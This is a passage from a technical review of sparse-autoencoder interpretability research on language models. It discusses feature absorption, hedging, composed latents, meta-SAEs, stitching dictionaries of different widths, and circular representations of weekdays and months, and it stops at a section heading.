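Single latents can be an unreliable point of comparison because their effects depend on context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B, testing each in many contexts, and measured how the scores for possible next tokens changed. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. A fair comparison between a group of latents and a single latent therefore needs many different prompts.

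A group can also have an effect that no member has alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They chose the latents, whose labels are about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, for their link to the model's answers to introspective questions, not for firing together. Subtracting a fixed amount of any one latent's direction left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting that amount of all three sometimes produced text with the format of a recipe and meaningless codes in place of the content.

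Subtracting all three latents' directions produced the codes in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Five other sets of three latents damaged the text in different ways but never produced the codes in 360 outputs. The evidence that the effect needs all three latents is weaker. Subtracting twice as much of one direction, which disturbed the activations about as much as subtracting all three, produced the codes in 1 of 90 outputs, and the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also subtracted the directions at every token, whether or not the latents were firing, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on these latents to write recipes.

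We may learn little about a latent's influence from how strongly its firing correlates with that of other latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used a small set of tasks to predict how much steering a latent would change the output. Once the prediction accounted for how rarely the latent fires, its correlation with other latents added no further information.

Researchers can instead group units by their contributions to the model's answers. A small test on GPT-2 small grouped latents whose contributions to answers about athletes' sports varied together. Suppressing up to four latents from the same group hurt the answers no more than suppressing the same number from different groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) similarly groups neurons by linking those that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. It then tests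 on new prompts whether removing each group changes the prediction and whether the group is sufficient for the prediction within a subset of layers.

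## Synthetic data where the true features are known

Researchers can isolate the effect of SAE training by inventing features, adding them together to make artificial activations and training an SAE on those. Any structure in the dictionary that the invented features lack must come from training. In such experiments, SAEs have learned latents with similar directions even though the features' directions were perpendicular. They have also learned latents that never fire together from features that often occur together.

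### Why one latent can cost less than two

Suppose two features with perpendicular unit directions a and b are both present with strength 1, so the activation is a + b. An SAE can reconstruct this activation with one latent for each feature, or with a single composed latent that has unit direction (a + b)/√2 and fires with strength √2.

| | Separate latents | One composed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
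| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |

The composed latent is sparser by both measures and just as accurate. If the features have strengths x and y, separate latents add x + y to the sparsity penalty, while a composed one adds √(x² + y²), which is always less. But a composed latent has a fixed direction, so it can match only one ratio of x to y.

If the features also occur alone, the SAE needs all three latents, and the separate ones must be inactive when both features are present. A simple encoder can do this. With the encoder vector a − b, the latent for a receives 1 when a occurs alone and 0 when b is also present. With the encoder vector √2(a + b) and the constant −√2, the composed latent receives 0 from either feature alone and √2 from both. Composition therefore requires extra latents, which a wide dictionary has room for.

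Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. Six basic latents, such as "red" and "triangle", can describe every input with two active at a time, while nine combination latents, such as "red triangle", need only one active at a time. An SAE with nine latents gets a lower loss from the combinations, even if the model stores only colours and shapes. However, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that two sets of N features have N² combinations but only 2N members. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations from 20 basic features, and each combination is rare. They expect SAEs to recover the basic features in such cases.

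The six basic features are all perpendicular, so of the nine combination latents, "red triangle" would have a cosine of 0.50 with the four that share its colour or shape, and 0 with the other four.

### Composed latents in two dimensions

Anders and colleagues tested Demian Till's argument that the L1 penalty pushes SAEs towards common combinations of features. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, giving each pair its own axis with the two members pointing in opposite directions. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

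In the first dataset, the two features in an input always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, halfway between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other. Only one of five runs with the same settings recovered any of the original features, and changing the learning rate or the L1 penalty did not reliably help. In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

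The team also tried penalising cosine similarity between decoder directions. This failed because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four original directions, so the penalty is the same for both sets.

Readers of the post objected that nothing in the data identified the axes the experimenters intended. The SAE receives only points in a plane, which any pair of perpendicular axes can describe. In the first dataset, equal strengths put every point on a diagonal, so the diagonals are arguably the right axes. Anders agreed that the SAEs were not really learning composed features in that case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

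The objection is weaker for the second dataset. Its points fill a square, and a point's position along one original axis reveals nothing about its position along the other. Positions along the two diagonals do depend on each other, so a method that looked for independent quantities could find the original axes. But the L1 penalty is slightly lower on average with diagonal latents, even though two latents are usually active either way. For a point (x, y), the penalty is |x| + |y| with latents along the original axes, which averages 1, and √2 times the larger of |x| and |y| with diagonal latents, which averages 0.94.

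Finally, the team made 75% of inputs contain just one feature. More SAEs then found the original features, but many still did not. If the network stored the features as before, the average penalty would be about 0.63 for the original axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. Since this favours the original axes, the remaining failures would come from training runs that got stuck at a solution with a higher penalty.

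### Absorption

Unlike colours and shapes, many concepts are nested. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced this nesting with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then allowed one feature, the child, to occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%.

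| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The parent without the child | Parent |
| Child | The child | Parent + child |
| Third | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |
| Fourth | Feature 3 | Feature 3 |

The parent latent stops firing when the child feature is present, because its encoder vector is roughly the parent direction minus the child direction and the two features' contributions cancel. The child latent supplies the parent direction instead.

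Training moves towards this solution because it lowers the sum of the activations while keeping reconstruction perfect. If the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent, then when both features are present, the parent latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child latent with strength √(1 + δ²). Their sum falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives a larger drop, from 2 to 1, because it lets the child's decoder direction have a length greater than one. They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. In such an SAE, when the parent latent stays off, another latent can fire in its place to reconstruct something else.

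Absorption distorts both of the usual measures of how latents are related, cosine similarity and the phi coefficient. The parent and child features have a cosine of 0 and a phi of 0.40, but their latents have a cosine of 0.71 and a phi of −0.11. The phi is negative because the two latents never fire together.

Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which one of the subcategories is "none of the others". In both absorption and ordinary splitting, no two of the resulting latents fire together. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies create solutions of this kind, where training can settle. In its example, one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the other three dog breeds.

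The takeover is often incomplete. When the parent feature's strength varied, the child latent could no longer supply exactly the right amount of the parent feature. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 for the parent alone.

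*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a dictionary keeps a latent for "fruit" and loses those for apples, bananas and pears. When k child features are present, one shared latent uses k − 1 fewer activations than separate latents but loses the distinct part of each child. If each distinct part has length α, the shared latent gives a lower loss once the sparsity penalty λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

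Chanin and colleagues found the parent-and-child pattern in language models too. A public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when naming the word's first letter. Removing everything in the latent except its component along the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent had taken over information that the model uses. All the SAEs they tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more.

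The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction estimated by a linear classifier, compared with 0.71 in the toy model. The best match among 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.08. The latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, which compensated for the low cosine. Absorption in a real dictionary can therefore stop a latent from firing on some inputs where it should, without making it and the absorbing latent look like close neighbours.

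### Too many latents, too few, and tied weights

The toy SAE in *A is for Absorption* had exactly one latent per feature, which would be a coincidence in practice. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, varied the number of latents. When an SAE had eight latents for four independent features, four latents learned the features, two died, one was a duplicate and one represented a combination of two features. Those two features occurred together only by chance, on 4% of inputs, so a composed latent is not evidence that its parts tend to occur together.

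Absorption and this kind of composition both need an encoder vector that differs from the decoder direction, which is impossible in a tied SAE because it uses the same vector for each. Given eight latents, a tied SAE learned the four features, and the other four latents died. It did equally well when one feature was the parent of two others.

Tying stopped working when there were too few latents. The researchers trained SAEs with five latents on 20 features. When the features were independent, tied and untied SAEs both picked the five that contributed most to the activations' squared length. The researchers then made a minor feature with no latent of its own present whenever either of two represented features was. The tied SAE mixed some of the minor feature into both of their latents. It also gave each of those two latents a small negative component of the other's feature, which kept all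 five latents perpendicular, so cosines between latents would not have revealed the problem.

The mixing did show in the firing strengths, whose distributions had several peaks because the mixed latents fired weakly when the minor feature occurred alone. Penalising weak firing fixed the toy SAE, but the team struggled to make this work on real language models. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed something like absorption, perhaps because they had fewer latents than the model has features.

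### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the shortage of latents in its simplest form, an SAE with a single latent. In one test a parent feature occurred in 25% of inputs, and a child occurred in a fifth of those. The child was therefore present in 5% of inputs and the parent was alone in 20%. Ideally the latent would represent the parent and ignore the child. But suppose its direction turns by an angle θ from the parent towards the child. The average squared error is then

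0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

A small turn reduces the second term by more than it increases the first. The error is lowest at θ ≈ 13°, where tan 2θ = 0.5 and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The trained SAE had a ratio of about a quarter.

They call this hedging. It differs from absorption in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
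| Features involved | Parent and child | Any that are correlated |
| Which of them have latents | Both | Only one |
| Encoder and decoder | Differ | Change in the same way |
| In wider SAEs | Worse | Better |

When two features tended to exclude each other, the latent representing one also contained a negative component of the other. A stronger L1 penalty could prevent hedging between features with a weak positive correlation, but not between parent and child features or between features that tended to exclude each other.

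Changing the width of an SAE therefore trades absorption against hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off within a single dictionary. They arrange latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. This discourages absorption, but the inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. In a toy example with one parent feature and three child features, giving the inner group's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two distortions roughly cancel. In Gemma 2 2B, reducing the weight of the inner groups improved several test scores, but the researchers do not expect this to remove both problems.

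Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. They gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training, then measured how far the original decoder directions had moved along the new latents compared with random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the movement fell sharply as SAEs got wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case they added a single latent for stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link to stylesheets. A latent's decoder direction therefore depends on which other features the dictionary has latents for.

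Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* describes an experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five latents per input reached an error of 2.73 by mixing correlated features, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. SAEs that started at the correct dictionary moved away from it during training.

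Mixing can give two latents similar directions because both are correlated with the same third feature. This matters for the finding by Li and colleagues that latents with related firing have related directions. If two latents each contain 0.3 times as much of a third feature as of their own, their cosine is about 0.08, four times the typical size for random directions in Gemma 2 2B. The cosine is the same if both shares are negative. For the layer that Li and colleagues studied, *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that 200 or more active latents is best, far more than the 41 active in their dictionary, though it used different SAEs.

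### Benchmarks with thousands of known features

A toy model with four features may behave differently from a dictionary with thousands. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The dataset also has weaker correlations between features, and some features are far more common than others. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

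They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, and scored how well each latent's firing matched its closest true feature. The score, F1, combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. Matryoshka SAEs scored best, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true feature labels reached 0.97, so the activations did contain the information. The SAEs with the most accurate reconstructions, which choose latents one at a time, matched the features poorly. These results describe trained SAEs and do not show that recovering the features is impossible. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own failure to recover known features.

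*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the dataset to check existing tests for ranking SAEs on language models. One test measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. At some settings, this test gave worse scores to SAEs that matched the true features better.

The dataset could also serve as a control for studies of dictionary structure. Its feature directions start out random and then move slightly apart, so parents are no closer to their children than to unrelated features. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, as expected by chance. Any tight families in a map of an SAE trained on this data would therefore come from how SAEs handle features that occur together. Comparing such a map with one from a real dictionary would help show how much of the real dictionary's structure comes from the language model.

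### Telling these patterns apart in a real dictionary

The true features are perpendicular in every row of this table, but several of these mechanisms still produce evidence that a researcher might take for organisation in the model.

| Mechanism | Cosine between latents | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Two combinations that share a part | 0.50 | Never together |
| A combination and one of its parts | 0.71 | Never together |
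| Full absorption | 0.71 in the toy, far lower for "short" | Never together, though the features occur together |
| Mixing in a shared correlate | Small but above chance | May change little |

High cosine similarity between two latents that never fire together is therefore a reason to suspect an SAE artifact, but not proof, because latents for Monday and Tuesday may also be similar and never fire together. In absorption, the general latent's encoder vector also points partly away from the specific feature, and a linear classifier can still detect the general feature where its latent does not fire. For composed latents, researchers have tried training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first.

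Toy experiments cannot show how common any of these mechanisms is in a language model. Their results depend on how often features occur and how strongly they are correlated, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings. The experiments also represent every feature as a single direction, which leaves out continuous quantities such as a position in a line.

If an experimenter builds synthetic data from the features "red" and "triangle", a latent for "red triangle" is wrong because the data has no such feature. A language model might have a separate direction for red triangles, as Bricken and colleagues expected for some of their "the" latents. If that direction were close to the sum of the "red" and "triangle" directions, the SAE could learn the same latent in both cases.

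## Latents that break down into other latents

SAEs in toy experiments learned composed latents such as "red triangle". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked for similar mixtures in the dictionaries of language-model SAEs by training a meta-SAE and by moving latents between SAEs of different widths.

### An SAE trained on decoder directions

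A meta-SAE is an ordinary SAE with unusual training data. Instead of activations, it receives the decoder directions of another SAE and rebuilds each one from a smaller dictionary of meta-latents:

dᵢ ≈ b + g₁(dᵢ)m₁ + g₂(dᵢ)m₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, b is a constant offset, each m is the direction of a meta-latent, and each g is how strongly that meta-latent contributes. Nearly all the g's are zero.

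The team started with a 49,152-latent SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four for each latent. Each meta-latent therefore contributed to about 85 latents on average, so it had to capture something that many of them share. To label the meta-latents, GPT-4o mini first described each latent from the text it fires on, then described what the latents that use each meta-latent have in common.

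| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Fame; scientists; German names and words; outer space; electrical energy; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Playing sport; leagues; Ireland; actions in general; an initial R |
| Android (the operating system) | Operating systems; phones; cities in California |

These lists describe what a latent adds to the reconstruction, not when it fires. Whenever the Einstein latent fires, it adds some of the "scientist" direction and some of the "German" direction, whatever the sentence is about. The dictionary's other latents for scientists might not fire at the same time.

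The list mixes facts about Einstein with the spelling of his name, so it isn't a definition of him either. The spelling part resembles absorption, in which the latent for "short" took over part of the "starts with S" direction. Some parts seem to be loose associations, such as Californian cities in the list for Android. Whatever is unique to Einstein may be in the remainder that the meta-latents don't reconstruct.

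### How well the parts fit

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so that remainder is large. If four perpendicular meta-latents each explained an equal share of the 55%, each would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.37 with the latent.

But 55% is far more than chance would give. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, or nearly 20% if all the directions lay within 200 dimensions. A trained meta-SAE would do somewhat better than random directions in both cases.

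Leask and colleagues tested the labels by giving GPT-4o mini those for a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong answers were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough. Choosing Einstein from a list of physicists would be a harder test. The labels also came partly from the correct latent, because GPT-4o mini had written each one by summarising a group of latents that included it.

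The team also compared the meta-latents with the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which had 3,072 latents and was trained on activations rather than decoder directions. Many meta-latents had a close match. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. The wide dictionary's latents are therefore roughly sums of a narrow dictionary's latents.

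We should not expect an exact match, because a meta-SAE gives every latent equal weight, while an ordinary SAE's training data contains common features far more often than rare ones. A subject with thousands of rarely used latents should therefore take up a larger share of the meta-SAE's dictionary than of an ordinary SAE's.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

If a wide dictionary only recombined the latents of a narrow one, it would contain no new information. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, developed a way to check this with two SAEs for the same layer:

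1. For each latent in the wider SAE, they find its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower one.
2. They call it a novel latent if this value is at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent if it is higher.
3. They insert the novel latents into the narrower SAE. Each keeps its own encoder and adds its usual contribution to the output.
4. They link each reconstruction latent to every narrow latent with which its cosine exceeds 0.7, which sorts the latents into connected groups.
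5. They swap one group at a time, removing the narrow SAE's members and inserting the wide SAE's members.

Bussmann and Leask first added each latent from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE on its own and measured the reconstruction error. They then combined the changes step by step to turn the narrower SAE into the wider one.

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
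| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. Most reconstruction latents raised the error when added to the narrower SAE, because it already supplied their contribution and the output then contained it twice.

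Inserting all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two SAEs. Swapping reconstruction latents mostly reduced the number of active latents. A wider dictionary therefore captures information the narrower one missed and represents what the narrower one already captured more sparsely.

For this pair, 43% of latents counted as novel, although *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later summarised the result of doubling the width as one-third. Both figures are well above what retraining alone would produce, since only 6% of latents counted as novel when the team compared SAEs of the same width.

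A latent can lower the error without being entirely new. Suppose the narrower SAE's reconstruction misses the activation by a vector r, and the added latent has direction d and strength f. The squared error then changes by

f² − 2f(r·d)

This is negative when r·d is greater than f/2, so the latent helps if the narrower SAE misses more than half of what it adds, even if that SAE already captures the rest.

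Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the later study used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. An equal mixture of three perpendicular latents has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so at the 0.7 threshold used for GPT-2 it would count as novel even if the narrower SAE had all three. But adding the mixture would raise the error if those three latents already fired in the right places, and only 29 novel latents raised it.

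Some reconstruction latents had a cosine above 0.7 with several latents in the narrower SAE, which Leask and colleagues interpret as interpolation or composition. Interpolation seems more likely in most of these cases. The squares of a latent's cosines with perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so its cosines with two such directions can both exceed 0.7 only slightly. The narrower SAE's latents must therefore usually resemble each other, with the reconstruction latent lying between them.

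### The case against a canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They argue that stitching shows that narrow SAEs are incomplete, and that the meta-SAE shows that the latents of wide SAEs are not atomic. Widening a dictionary fixes the incompleteness but makes the latents less atomic, so they conclude that no single width gives a canonical set.

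They recommend trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text, the effect of width differed between datasets. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Bussmann and Leask combined only the novel latents from SAEs of many widths, which might be expected to avoid the problem, and retrained the decoder. A combined dictionary with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304, but the combined dictionaries were much less sparse. One with 10,485 latents had an average of 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

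Researchers need a separate test for whether a dictionary is unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the directions. An SAE could meet this condition at every width and still learn a different dictionary at each one, so researchers could not choose a width from identifiability alone.

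### Real parts or overlapping directions

The argument about atomicity depends on what the meta-latents are. GPT-2 may build its representation of Einstein from parts, adding its "scientist" and "German" features whenever it reads the name. Since these features would always accompany the name, the sparsest description would merge them into one latent, and the meta-SAE would separate them again.

The researchers used such parts to edit what GPT-2 small predicts about cities. From the Tokyo latent, they removed the meta-latents for cities, names starting with T and Japan, then added the Paris latent's meta-latent for features of Romance languages. The model now favoured French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still placed the city in Japan and Asia, as we would expect if the parts were separate. But they found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents.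 A meta-latent for words ending in "-us" could also make the model place Tokyo in France, which its label does not explain.

Alternatively, the meta-SAE's results may only reflect overlap between related directions. Suppose the latents for individual scientists each consist of a shared direction plus a private one, and any two have a cosine of 0.5. A single meta-latent along the shared direction would explain half of each latent's squared length, which equals the cosine. GPT-4o mini would label it "scientists". This would happen even if the model had no "scientist" feature and placed the names close together only because they occur in similar text. The tight groups of true features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured would give the same result.

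Researchers could separate these readings by training the same meta-SAE on an artificial control dictionary whose latents overlap but do not share parts in different combinations. They could assign each latent to only one group and match the real dictionary's overall spread of directions and the size and tightness of its groups. They could not match every cosine, because the control would then be a rotated or reflected copy of the original. If four meta-latents explained much more of the real dictionary than of the control, that would be evidence of parts that recombine, with "German" shared by Einstein and Beethoven and "scientist" by Einstein and Marie Curie. The use of four meta-latents is not evidence in itself, because the researchers set that number.

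Such a control is needed even when latents have readable labels and edits succeed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and did as well or better when used to edit facts such as a city's country. Even SAEs with completely random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the edits, compared with about 0.73. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that interpretability scores are often similar even when the language model itself is untrained.

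A dictionary with random decoder directions would also be a good control for the five-way quiz, because its latents can have sensible labels even though their directions share no parts. If GPT-4o mini still matched these latents to their meta-latents much more often than the chance rate of 20%, its score would have to come from something other than shared parts.

Some of the decomposability comes from how SAEs are trained. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on a standard dictionary and on a Matryoshka dictionary, each with 36,864 latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the standard dictionary and 42% in the Matryoshka dictionary, and the gap grew with width. A likely reason is that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.49 for standard SAEs and 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs. The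 42% could reflect parts that exist in the model, overlap between related concepts, or training pressures that the Matryoshka design does not remove.

### Penalising latents that decompose easily

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used decomposability as a training signal. The method trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together, alternating ten steps of the first with five of the second. The meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the current decoder directions, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

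penalty = λ₂ × average over i of exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ, λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfectly reconstructed direction contributes 1 to the average. With σ² = 1, a direction of length one contributes 0.64 if the squared error is 0.45, and 0.37 if the meta-SAE reconstructs none of it.

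Levinson tested nine settings on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. Each cell of this table lists the change in the average absolute phi coefficient between latents, then the change in reconstruction error, both relative to one SAE trained alone.

| λ₂ | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9%, +2.0% | −3.8%, +3.5% | −3.5%, +1.8% |
| 0.3 | −1.5%, +5.5% | −7.5%, +9.3% | −4.4%, +5.7% |
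| 1.0 | +3.8%, +13.1% | +2.8%, +19.6% | +2.6%, +13.5% |

Levinson chose the setting that lowered phi by 7.5%. Replacing the activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

Interpretability improved slightly on a test in which a language model reads a description of a latent and tries to tell a real example of its firing from an altered one. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average rose 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved.

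On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the interpretability score by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents, and it raised the reconstruction error by 8.2%. After further training, the increase in prediction loss was 2.5%, compared with 2.2% for the SAE trained alone. The changes in phi were small and mixed. Levinson treats the Gemma results as provisional because most of these measurements took place before the SAEs had finished training.

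The phi result for GPT-2 large depends heavily on the baseline. Four other SAEs trained alone had an average phi of 0.00215, compared with 0.00227 for the SAE used in the main comparison. The jointly trained SAE's value was about 0.00210, so its advantage over the average of the other four is only about 2%.

Levinson considers several other explanations for the improvements. Lower firing rates are an unlikely explanation because both SAEs averaged 64 active latents and had similar distributions of firing rates. Dead latents are not responsible, since the joint SAE had none. Better reconstruction cannot explain the higher interpretability scores, because reconstruction got worse. Joint training with λ₂ set to zero had no systematic effect, so the penalty itself seems to matter. But its effect does not grow steadily with λ₂, as Levinson claims, because the strongest penalty raised phi at all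 three values of σ².

The latents may have become narrower without becoming more atomic, and this alternative is the hardest to exclude. Levinson responds with examples in which one latent of the ordinary SAE corresponds to several in the joint SAE. A latent for "too" split into one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too"). On Gemma, a latent for "cookies" split into food and web-browser senses. However, ordinary feature splitting could produce the same pattern, and comparing two ordinary SAEs in the same way would show how often it does. The new latents are also not always easier to interpret. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, while its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

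These examples also involve a different kind of atomicity. Separating two senses of "too" gives latents that fire on different tokens, whereas separating Einstein into "scientist" and "German" would give latents that fire together on the same token, which could raise co-occurrence. In the example of the nine coloured shapes, if all combinations are equally common, the more atomic dictionary, with six latents for the separate colours and shapes, scores worse. Its average absolute phi is 0.20, compared with 0.125 for a dictionary of nine latents such as "red triangle".

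Levinson acknowledges that splitting a latent can raise or lower phi, but expects weak blending across many pairs to dominate the average. A more direct test would train a new meta-SAE on each finished dictionary and compare how much variance each meta-SAE explains, as Bussmann and colleagues did for Matryoshka SAEs. Using a new meta-SAE matters because the main SAE could learn to avoid the directions in the dictionary of the meta-SAE it was trained with, yet remain just as easy for another meta-SAE to decompose.

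## Days of the week on a circle

A meta-SAE breaks latents into parts that are each a single direction. But a model might need several dimensions to represent some things, and a single direction would then capture only part of the representation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched SAE dictionaries for such cases in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The clearest cases they found were the days of the week and the months of the year, each arranged in order around a circle. Mendel used this example to argue against the superposition hypothesis.

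### What makes a feature irreducible

Any two features span a plane, so finding a plane is weak evidence of a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues wanted to exclude planes made up of two simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it in one of two ways. The parts may be independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis. An irreducible feature cannot be split in either way.

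Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the team used two scores:

S(f) = min over rotations of I(a; b)

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

S is the separability index. I(a; b) is the mutual information between the parts, in bits, and a value near zero means some rotation makes them independent. M is the mixture index, the largest share of the points that a thin, straight band can capture. The constant ε, set to 0.1, controls the band's width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

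For seven points exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, S is about 2 bits, and M is 0.29 because a band can cover only two of the seven. If each point had its own axis instead, M would be 0.86, because six of the seven points are at zero on any one axis. Neither score uses labels, so a heptagon with the days in scrambled order would score the same as one in calendar order.

### The search

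The method has three steps:

1. Group latents with similar decoder directions. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the team used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. The SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many for that method. There they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster.
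2. Reconstruct activations from one cluster at a time, setting all other latents to zero and skipping tokens on which nothing in the cluster fires.
3. Run PCA on the reconstructions and look for shapes in the planes of neighbouring components, either by eye or with the two scores.

The linking method can group all the latents on a circle even though those on opposite sides point in very different directions. If seven directions were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.62 and directions two steps apart a cosine of −0.22. The links between neighbours would still join all seven into one group.

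Engels and colleagues first tried the approach on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. It recovered both circles almost exactly, but they had set the number of clusters to two.

The search found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for the days and months in Mistral 7B. The circle was usually in the second and third components, because the first mostly measured how strongly the cluster fired. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

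GPT-2's weekday plane had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475, so it is less regular than an ideal heptagon. The cone may explain part of this, since tokens on which the cluster fires weakly fall near the centre regardless of the day, and a single band can contain many of them.

### Why reconstructions show the order more clearly

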